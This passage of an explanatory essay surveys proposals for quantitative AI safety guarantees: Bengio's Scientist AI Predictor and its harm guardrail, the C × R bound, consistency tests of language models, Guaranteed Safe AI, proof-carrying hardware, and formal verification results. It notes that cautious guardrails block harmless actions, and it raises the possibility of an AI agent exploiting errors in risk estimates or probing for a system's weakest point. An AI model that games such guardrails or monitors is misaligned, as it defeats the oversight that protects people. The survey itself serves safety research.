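Nobody can add up the contributions of all possible programs, so the Predictor has to learn to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise, but they don't give a formula for one. Some evidence suggests that neural networks can learn this kind of approximation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses controlled tests of small networks against exact Bayesian answers. It concludes that trained networks can come close to such answers, but that this does not make training itself a form of Bayesian updating.

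The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the Explainer's help. To help, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what the answer would be if it were true or false, and the system averages those answers, weighted by their probabilities. For a conjecture, the intermediate statement might be that a proof sketch is sound. If the sketch has a 70% chance of being sound, and the conjecture would have a 40% chance of being true if the sketch were unsound, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. A perfectly trained Predictor would give the same answer with or without the Explainer.

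### Withholding an answer

The system would use the Predictor as a guardrail before releasing an answer. Designers first specify a harmful event. The Predictor then estimates the probability p of that event in two cases, one where the system releases the answer and one where it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the event, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold.

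If the chance of harm is one in a million without the answer and three in a million with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.4 would all pass, but together they could multiply the odds of harm by about 55. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole series of answers. They say designers must check or assume that the ideal posterior, used as a guardrail, would stay within that limit.

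Some forecasts also change what they predict. If publishing a high probability of a bank failure makes depositors flee, the bank may have a 90% chance of failing after a forecast of 90% and a 10% chance after a forecast of 10%, so either forecast would be right if published. If people prevent a flood whenever they are warned of it, no forecast may stay right once published, much as a system cannot know exactly what probability it assigns to the probabilistic liar sentence. The software around the Predictor would use explicit rules to choose among several consistent forecasts or, if none exists, release one that is as close to consistent as possible.

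An earlier critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, questioned on philosophical grounds whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design at least has variables for the Predictor's released answers, so the Predictor can estimate their effects.

### The safety theorem and what it rests on

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if, according to the ideal posterior, using it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the overall limit, even with the guardrail in place.

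Group all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. Then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

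Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, with the guardrail wrongly approving all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10^(−20,000). They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption, because one shared cause could produce all the errors. If 1% of Predictors fail to recognise a slow kind of manipulation, the share that approve all 10,000 replies might be close to 1%.

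They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that rewards harm, but they accept that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor.

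Bengio and colleagues also prove that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare with enough training. An answer is overconfident if, for example, the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will be given. The result follows directly, because such an overconfident answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether training would converge in this way.

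They also prove that the posterior has a symmetry called consequence-invariance. If the prior treats two futures as interchangeable, swapping them throughout a question doesn't change the answer. In their example, the released forecasts affect whether a marker steps left or right along a line. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the marker towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because the swap doesn't move 0.

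| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Overconfident answers become rare | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
| Dangerous Predictors have probability at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite; informal arguments that the product is small |
| Some causal model in the class is correct | Assumed |
| The data eventually reveal everything observable that bears on which causal models are right | Assumed |
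| The future follows mechanisms that already operated in the past | Assumed |
| "X is true" keeps its meaning in fields where the data contain only people's claims | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Contextualization procedure and training objective | Requirements stated, neither built |

Contextualization may be the hardest of these parts to build. Someone has to decide which measurements are reliable enough to include in the data as facts, and a mistake in that decision would distort even the ideal posterior.

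### What the Predictor would make of the digits of pi

Mathematical statements are variables like any others. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior may be exactly 0 or 1 for anything that follows deductively from the data, but they don't assume that the Predictor finds all such consequences. It might give the digit sentence a probability of 0.1 when the ideal answer is 0 or 1. This error would come from limited computation, and they leave quantifying it to future work.

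The Predictor therefore has no separate standard for a good answer to a calculation that it can't finish. For the claim that a far-off digit is 7, logical induction and the Benford test both favour a probability of 0.1 over 0.97, provided no efficient method can predict such digits. A training objective that measures only distance from the posterior would favour 0.97 if the digit were 7 and the posterior gave that claim probability 1. The Predictor might still learn from the digits in its data to answer 0.1, but the theory doesn't explain why it should.

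Even the ideal answer may not be 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework does not handle logical constraints natively. A mass in kilograms determines the same mass in pounds and vice versa, but a causal model has to treat one as the cause of the other, and no data could show which. Arithmetic seems to raise a similar problem. The prior gives positive probability to every causal model, and in some of them a random bit decides whether the digit sentence is true. Data that don't bear on this digit can't rule out all of those models, so the sentence's posterior probability would be strictly between 0 and 1. A coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic has to give every theorem probability 1, so the posterior would not be coherent in this sense.

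If a designer allowed only causal models that respect arithmetic, the posterior would be coherent, but no program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic.

The posterior is hard to compute even without this constraint. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that return a rule for every variable, so there is no direct way to average over all causal models. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior intractable, which is a weaker claim than calling it uncomputable. The Predictor accepts only questions up to a fixed length, so with a finite vocabulary there are finitely many questions. Some finite table therefore contains all the right answers to any chosen number of decimal places, but knowing that the table exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Limiting the length and running time of the causal models would make the posterior computable in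 principle, but it might exclude the correct causal model, and the argument for accuracy requires that model to be included.

Computability also affects how the system would deal with uncertain events. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, suggests replacing "harm will occur" with "the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95", meaning the posterior probability. Given the data, the second statement is a mathematical claim that is already true or false, and Bengio argues that enough computation would settle it. If a program can compute the posterior to any desired accuracy, his argument holds except when the probability falls exactly on an endpoint. If a program can only produce estimates that converge to the posterior, with no known bound on their error, the claim may stay unsettled however long the program runs.

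### How consistent language models are now

Researchers can already test whether existing language models have the consistency that the Predictor would need. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models with 1,590 questions each. Each test item gives the model some records about an invented situation and asks several questions about it. The model answers each question in a separate conversation, so it can't see its other answers.

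In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, says that it won't, and the records leave it unclear whether the Gazette is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

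Potash asked for each of these numbers, then compared the language model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. The two should agree even if all the answers are wrong. The table gives the results in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

| Language model | Average gap between direct and assembled answers | Variation in the gap when reworded | Inconsistency that persists across wordings | Average error of direct answers |
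|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent figure gives extra weight to large gaps and comes from a smaller set of items, so it can exceed the average gap. It is clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but most of GLM's seems to come from unstable answers, so averaging several attempts would help. Gemini's inconsistencies mostly remain when the question is reworded.

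All seven language models did well on simpler checks. Their probabilities for a set of alternatives, such as an event and its negation, typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The models were also nearly consistent when the records stated every number and the task was a short calculation. The largest gaps came from items that described the sources only in words like "usually" and asked about several linked claims at once. On those items, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning about the same question did not make the answers more consistent.

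*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on factual subjects, at most 0.21% of the pairs it measured satisfied four coherence rules exactly. Most violations were small. The typical change needed to restore coherence was 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the definitions of words. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that answers from separate conversations should be coherent with one another, because separate prompts give estimates of quantities that belong to a single probability distribution.

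None of these checks measures calibration. Potash could measure errors because the correct probabilities follow from the numbers used to generate each item, but low error on invented cases, such as the textile plant, doesn't guarantee good forecasts about real ones. Real facts and forecasts have no known probability, so testing calibration on them requires many questions whose answers are later settled.

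Potash's results offer only limited support for the Explainer. The assembled answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the language model. When the two answers were far apart, the assembled one was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. None of these models had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose, which would penalise disagreement between the two answers.

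### Objections and replies

Many English statements have more than one meaning. "This solvent is safe to keep at home" may be true if it is kept in a locked cupboard and false if it is kept on a shelf that a child can reach. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to spread its probability over the possible readings. If the safer reading has a weight of 0.7 and a one in 10,000 chance of harm, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and a one in ten chance, the overall estimate is about 3%, which might be enough to trigger the guardrail. This only works if the Predictor includes the second reading, which they assume it will with enough data and computation. The user also can't tell from the 3% that most of the risk comes from one reading of the sentence. Agreed settlement conditions would reduce the ambiguity, but someone would have to write them.

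Moral claims are harder to handle because they may have no truth value. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can record "A said that torture is wrong", which is true or false even if the moral claim is neither. They do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth. The Explainer must also include the moral claim itself as a variable whenever someone asserts it, so the designers still have to decide whether "torture is wrong" is an assertion with a truth value, like the flat-Earth claim, or an expression of preference, like "Red is the best color".

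The factual form could also change its meaning during training. "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X", especially in subjects such as history or psychology, where the data contain little except what people have said. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the intended meaning because one fact can explain many separate reports, measurements and translations. That seems plausible for the shape of the Earth, where measurements would expose a popular error. It is less convincing where everyone makes the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, because both meanings then fit the records equally well. Bengio named this kind of drift when asked at the 2025 talk which part of the plan might be hardest. The proposed tests include comparing answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and checking that paraphrases and translations get the same probability.

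The Predictor might also encode information that it can't or doesn't express. Bengio replies that if we read the Predictor's answers as "true", "false" or "unknown", it may answer "unknown" to questions it could have worked out, but its confident answers can be trusted given enough data and computation. A cautious guardrail can therefore block an action when the answer is "unknown". This protects people but blocks some harmless actions, and it depends on the convergence that the overconfidence theorem assumes. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that text alone can't reveal whether a language model knows it is making something up, because training can shape the text freely. It recommends also looking at by-products of the computation, such as how evenly the network spreads its probability over possible next words. The same concern would apply to the Predictor's stated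 probabilities, since training shapes those too.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In Potash's tests, GPT's direct answers were off by 0.25 in log-odds on average even when they agreed closely with its assembled answers. That is about six percentage points for a probability near 50%. A large gap between the two answers was still a useful warning of error. Gemini's average error was 0.41 when its two answers nearly agreed and 1.68 when they were far apart.

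Bengio and colleagues answer that their objective would penalise any departure from the posterior, whether or not the answers are consistent with one another. But nobody has the posterior to compare the answers with, so training would have to score a Predictor by how well it explains the records and how well its answers fit together. A false account could do well on both. They also reply that a false account that hides a serious danger would be extremely rare among Predictors with the same loss, and that nothing in training would favour it. In the safety theorem, this means that R and C are small, but nobody has yet measured them.

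## How these probabilities enter a safety guarantee

The limit C × R on dangerous Predictors is one attempt to put a number on the safety of an AI system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a whole family of such attempts. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that combines three parts:

- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
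- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The safety sentence has the same parts. M is the world model, and the specification consists of the definition of "unsafe state" and the limit of one in a million per year. The argument based on adding up 8,760 hourly risks serves as the verifier.

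In the formal definition, a specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding unsafe states for a year. The verifier computes or estimates that number. Policy K would need a value above 0.999999 to count as safe.

A world model may also allow several probability distributions instead of one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian who may stop, walk on or run, and the chance of a collision is two, five or nine in ten million. If the model allows all three, the verifier must use the highest figure, nine in ten million, and nobody has to estimate how likely each action is. The designers still need to be confident that the pedestrian has no fourth option, such as turning back.

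### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The last column of the table lists what people still have to take on trust, apart from the world model and the specification.

| Grade | What the verifier does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | Everything |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which may be improvised, standardised or randomly generated from templates | Whether untested cases are like the tested ones |
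| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at grade 5 also using the system's internal states | Whether the search would have found the failures |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever | How much it has not covered yet |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much is left | What happens in the part that is left |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure | Whether the proof checker is sound |
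| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, though readers can also check the proof |

At grades 6 and 7, as with a limit-computable probability, nobody can tell how close the current answer is to the final one. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least grade 8. A heuristic estimate of a rare failure would not reach grade 9, because it doesn't bound the true probability.

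Ordinary tests can also support a bound on the failure rate, but only a modest one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

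World models and specifications have grades as well. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom for world models. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proven to follow from the laws of physics. The top grade needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the verdicts of a panel of judges to a complete formal account of everything people want. One system can mix grades, for example by combining an exact description of its sensors with a loose description of the people around it.

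### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a verifier has proved the safety sentence. The designers assign a 5% probability that M is inaccurate, a 2% probability that the specification doesn't capture what they meant, and a 0.01% probability that the proof checker is unsound. If the system causes the kind of harm they wanted to prevent, at least one of these three failures must have occurred.

| What went wrong | Probability | Source of the figure |
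|---|---|---|
| M is inaccurate | 5% | Credence |
| The specification misses some harm | 2% | Credence |
| The checker accepted an invalid proof | 0.01% | Credence |
| None of these, but the system failed anyway | At most 0.0001% | Proof |
| Any of the above | At most 7.0101% | Sum |

The last step uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For two events, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term can't exceed P(B). Adding further events one at a time gives the general rule.

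The sum counts any overlap between the events more than once, so it may be too high but is never too low. It doesn't require the events to be independent. If they were, the probability that at least one occurs would be about 6.9%. If the less likely events could occur only when the most likely one did, it would be about 5%.

The one-in-a-million limit is the only one of these figures that comes from a proof, and it is a probability inside the safety sentence. Proving a limit a million times lower would reduce the total only from 7.0101% to 7.0100%, while halving the doubt about M would reduce it to about 4.5%. For the total to be near one in a million, the doubts about M and the specification must be about that small too. It is hard to imagine what evidence would justify that much confidence in a description of a busy street.

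Logical uncertainty enters a safety case when the designers can't find a proof of the safety sentence and rely on their credence in it instead. If that credence is 0.9, a 10% doubt replaces the 0.01% doubt about the checker, and the total doubt rises to about 17%. The designers would also need a reason to trust the 0.9, as they would for a logical inductor's price.

The 7% is an upper limit, and the probability of harm may be lower, because an inaccurate world model or a flawed specification doesn't always lead to harm. Suppose an inaccurate world model leads to harm one time in a hundred, and a flawed specification one time in ten. The total is then 0.05% + 0.2% + 0.01% + 0.0001%, or about 0.26%. But the one in a hundred and the one in ten are credences too, and they may be too low for an AI system that searches through many plans, since the plans that score best may be the ones where the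 specification is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for a world model that may go wrong at any step. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the world model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, this bound is 93% for 30 days and 42% for a year. The formula assumes that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the union bound gives 1 − nε, which is also about 93% for 30 days but 12% for a year.

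This is one reason to run a system for a limited time and verify it again before continuing, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. They also want monitors that detect signs that the world model is wrong. A moving car can't just switch off when a monitor raises an alarm, so it needs a simpler backup controller that can bring it to a safe stop. If the monitor and backup together prevented nine out of ten failures that an inaccurate M would cause, the 5% in the table would become 0.5%. Claiming that reduction would require evidence that they prevent that many failures.

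### Machines that run only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a stronger guarantee, with proofs at every point where an AI system could do serious damage. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. Such software comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want the industry to adopt hardware that runs nothing else.

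Their example is a terrorist group that tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for people. Chips in data centres would not run uncertified design software, DNA synthesis machines would not make the virus's DNA, and drones would not take off carrying it. An attacker would have to get past all of these checks.

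Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed software to be ordinary programs with proofs, not neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then turn these methods into such programs. AI could write both the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python. The check works even if the AI that wrote the proof is hostile, because no intelligence can make an invalid proof valid.

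They argue that this is probably the only way to control AI systems that surpass humans:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from them.
2. Computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if it is hostile or works for someone who is.

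Step 2 is correct for an exact description of a finite machine, since checking every state would settle the question. It fails for an idealised program with unlimited memory, because a safety property of such a program can be true and still have no proof, like the Gödel sentence G. The property is then violated only in non-standard models, after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number, so no attacker can reach the violation.

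A larger difficulty is that a safety property of a large computer could, like the digit sentence, have a proof that nobody can find. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that the computer has a flaw, let alone one an attacker could find. The argument works better as advice to a cautious defender, who can't tell a secure system from an insecure one without a proof.

A proof also covers only what its axioms describe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. An ordinary mathematical description of memory rules this out. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this gap, and their list of open problems includes bounding the error when engineers describe a physical device as a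 computation.

Specifications also have gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that meets this specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password.

The proposal includes probabilities inside the statements to be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro want verification tools for programs that involve chance, which could prove that the probability of a bad outcome is below a given limit. They are much warier of credences, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate what people believe. Even so, anyone who relies on the hardware they propose needs a credence that the factory built it as designed.

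### The worst theory that is still plausible

Designers who are unsure which world model is right can work with many at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls each candidate model a theory and assumes that its posterior probability can be calculated.

Suppose there are three theories, and someone wants to know how likely an action is to cause harm.

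| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 60% |

The weighted average is about 1.7%. If theory 3 is true, that is far too low, and a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 2% chance of harm would allow this one. Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest chance of harm among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.01, all three theories are plausible and the guardrail uses 60%. With α = 0.05, theory 3 is no longer plausible and the guardrail uses 5%.

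They prove that if α is less than δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) among the plausible theories τ,

at every time and for every action considered. The proof is short:

1. Consider 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. On average, new data never increase this number.
2. If it were the price of a share, nobody could expect to profit by holding the share. So the probability that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, since otherwise a buyer could profit on average by waiting for that moment to sell.
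3. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ × P(true theory), which is more than α.
4. The probabilities of all theories sum to 1, so no theory needs a posterior probability above α to count as plausible. The true theory therefore stays on the list, and the largest chance of harm on the list is at least as large as the true one.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its chance of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm. In the example it would pick theory 3. Bengio and colleagues prove that some amount of data is enough, but they don't show how much, and they consider the assumption of independent draws unrealistic.

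The general result requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and the designers have to know roughly how large its prior is to choose α. This is a severe requirement if the prior favours short descriptions. If the prior halves with every extra bit, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. Almost any theory that the data don't rule out would then count as plausible. For most actions, at least one of these theories would probably predict that harm is nearly certain.

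The guarantee also contains several probabilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose the guardrail reports at most a 0.1% chance of harm for an action, with δ = 5%, and the designers think there is a 10% chance that the true theory is not among the candidates. The union bound then limits the total risk only to about 15%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small gambling game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with random rewards, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The rewards depended on ten hidden bits, which gave 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At that setting, it usually underestimated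 the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

Even a guardrail given the true theory failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Outside a toy game, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. The Scientist AI Predictor is a later design for approximating it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects the approximation to improve with more computing power, so this kind of safety could grow along with AI capabilities. He also asks how designers could be sure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

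### From English to a formal specification

Most safety requirements begin as ordinary-language claims, such as "the robot must not hurt anyone". Someone has to translate them into a formal language, and a well-formed translation can still be wrong. In 2024 the Planetarium benchmark tested how well language models translate English descriptions of planning problems into a language that planning software can read. GPT-4o's translations described a problem the software could solve 94.4% of the time, but the right problem only 24.8% of the time. For example, if the request is to put the red block on the blue one and the translation puts the blue block on the red one, the software will find a valid plan for the wrong task.

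AI systems have improved a lot since Planetarium. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 programming tasks, requires a formal specification, a program and proofs in Lean. The original evaluation recorded one complete success, and newer systems have achieved up to 59. Most attempts on CLEVER still fail, and the results don't measure progress since Planetarium because the tasks are different.

In mathematics, AI can now do far larger translations. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, mostly by itself, turned the proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, because Lean checks the proof, and the theorem's statement is a single line about whole numbers that a mathematician can compare with what Fermat wrote. A definition of harm is much longer, and there is no agreed original to compare it with.

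Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding the terms that are hardest to define where possible. Nobody has a formal definition of "correctly recognises a pedestrian", but "the car does not hit anything" is much easier to define and closer to what people care about. Designers can also replace a vague term, such as "harm", with something measurable, such as hospital admissions. The danger is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people or machines start to optimise it (Goodhart's law). For example, a system could meet a specification based on low admissions by discouraging people from going to hospital.

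Another option is to keep several translations. Suppose the designers give credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08 to three formal versions of a requirement, and 0.02 to the possibility that all three are wrong. If they prove that the system satisfies all three, it doesn't matter which is right, and only the 2% doubt remains. This approach becomes harder when the versions conflict, since a system that satisfies one may have to violate another. AI could help by finding situations where two versions disagree, so that people can decide which they meant.

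As proofs get easier to produce, more of the work goes into specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked an AI system to formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this point, but it follows from what a proof is.

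### What people had proved by late 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be able to prove properties of real programs quickly and in large numbers. They were right about one important kind of property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, a proof language like Lean.

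The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where such tests enter the libraries. They establish that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. This move from grade 4 or 5 to grade 9 on the scale above took a few weeks.

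The proofs have the three parts of a safety guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of Linux on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. The specification is that the program finishes normally, and the verifier is Rocq's checker. The statement contains no probability because the limit on failures is zero.

The specification is narrow, however. An image library could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy it. The proofs also don't cover other ways of entering the libraries.

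All 239 proofs depend on the same description of the processor and of Linux. If each proof had a 0.01% chance of containing or relying on an error, the probability of at least one faulty proof would be at most about 2.4%, by the union bound. But if the shared description is the only likely source of error, that probability is close to 0.01%, and an error in the description could invalidate all the proofs.

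The x86 processor design is much more common than RISC-V and harder to describe formally. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which the companies believe is the first of its kind. Both this project and Anthropic's verify the finished machine code rather than the source code that programmers write, so people don't have to trust the compiler that translates source code into machine code.

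They still have to trust whatever lies outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The error was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program runs on, not in the proven code. In the combined-risk table, this kind of error belongs with the 5% doubt about the world model.

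Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is using Lean to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library, according to his slides. This is a small part of the 2023 proposal, which also needs hardware that checks proofs.

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme in this area, has moved in the same direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £59 million, and its original director was David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan was to build mathematical tools, develop specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate guarantees for physical systems.

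In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop the specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. As a first demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet.

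According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, made cybersecurity the main focus, and published a revised plan in May 2026. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty in modelling the physical world, and still lists energy grids and clinical trials among possible demonstrations. But the new focus is on software, where accurate world models are easiest to write.

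### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that no world model can be accurate enough for an AI system that acts freely among people. Small differences in the weather grow until forecasts fail, and markets and crowds react to what the system does. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it.

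They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This avoids overstating the guarantee but may leave it useless. If the designers allow for everything a crowd might do, the best provable limit on the yearly risk could be 40%, which is too high for anyone to approve the system.

Their boldest reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. However, an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier can use.

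Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A regulator can dispute a stated 5% doubt, but has much less to examine when a company says only that its tests went well. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though doing so does not make them more likely to be true. Tests can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to include in the world model, as the fuzz test of zlib did.

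Bridges are an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this by designing for loads heavier than any they expected, so they didn't need to predict every lorry and gust of wind. The comparison is limited because a hostile AI system, unlike traffic or wind, might deliberately look for the weakest point.

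Narrow guarantees have better prospects, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of them to succeed even if the ambitious ones fail. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will not make certain pathogens requires an accurate description of the machine and a list of prohibited sequences, but no model of society. The machine would still make a dangerous virus that was missing from the list.
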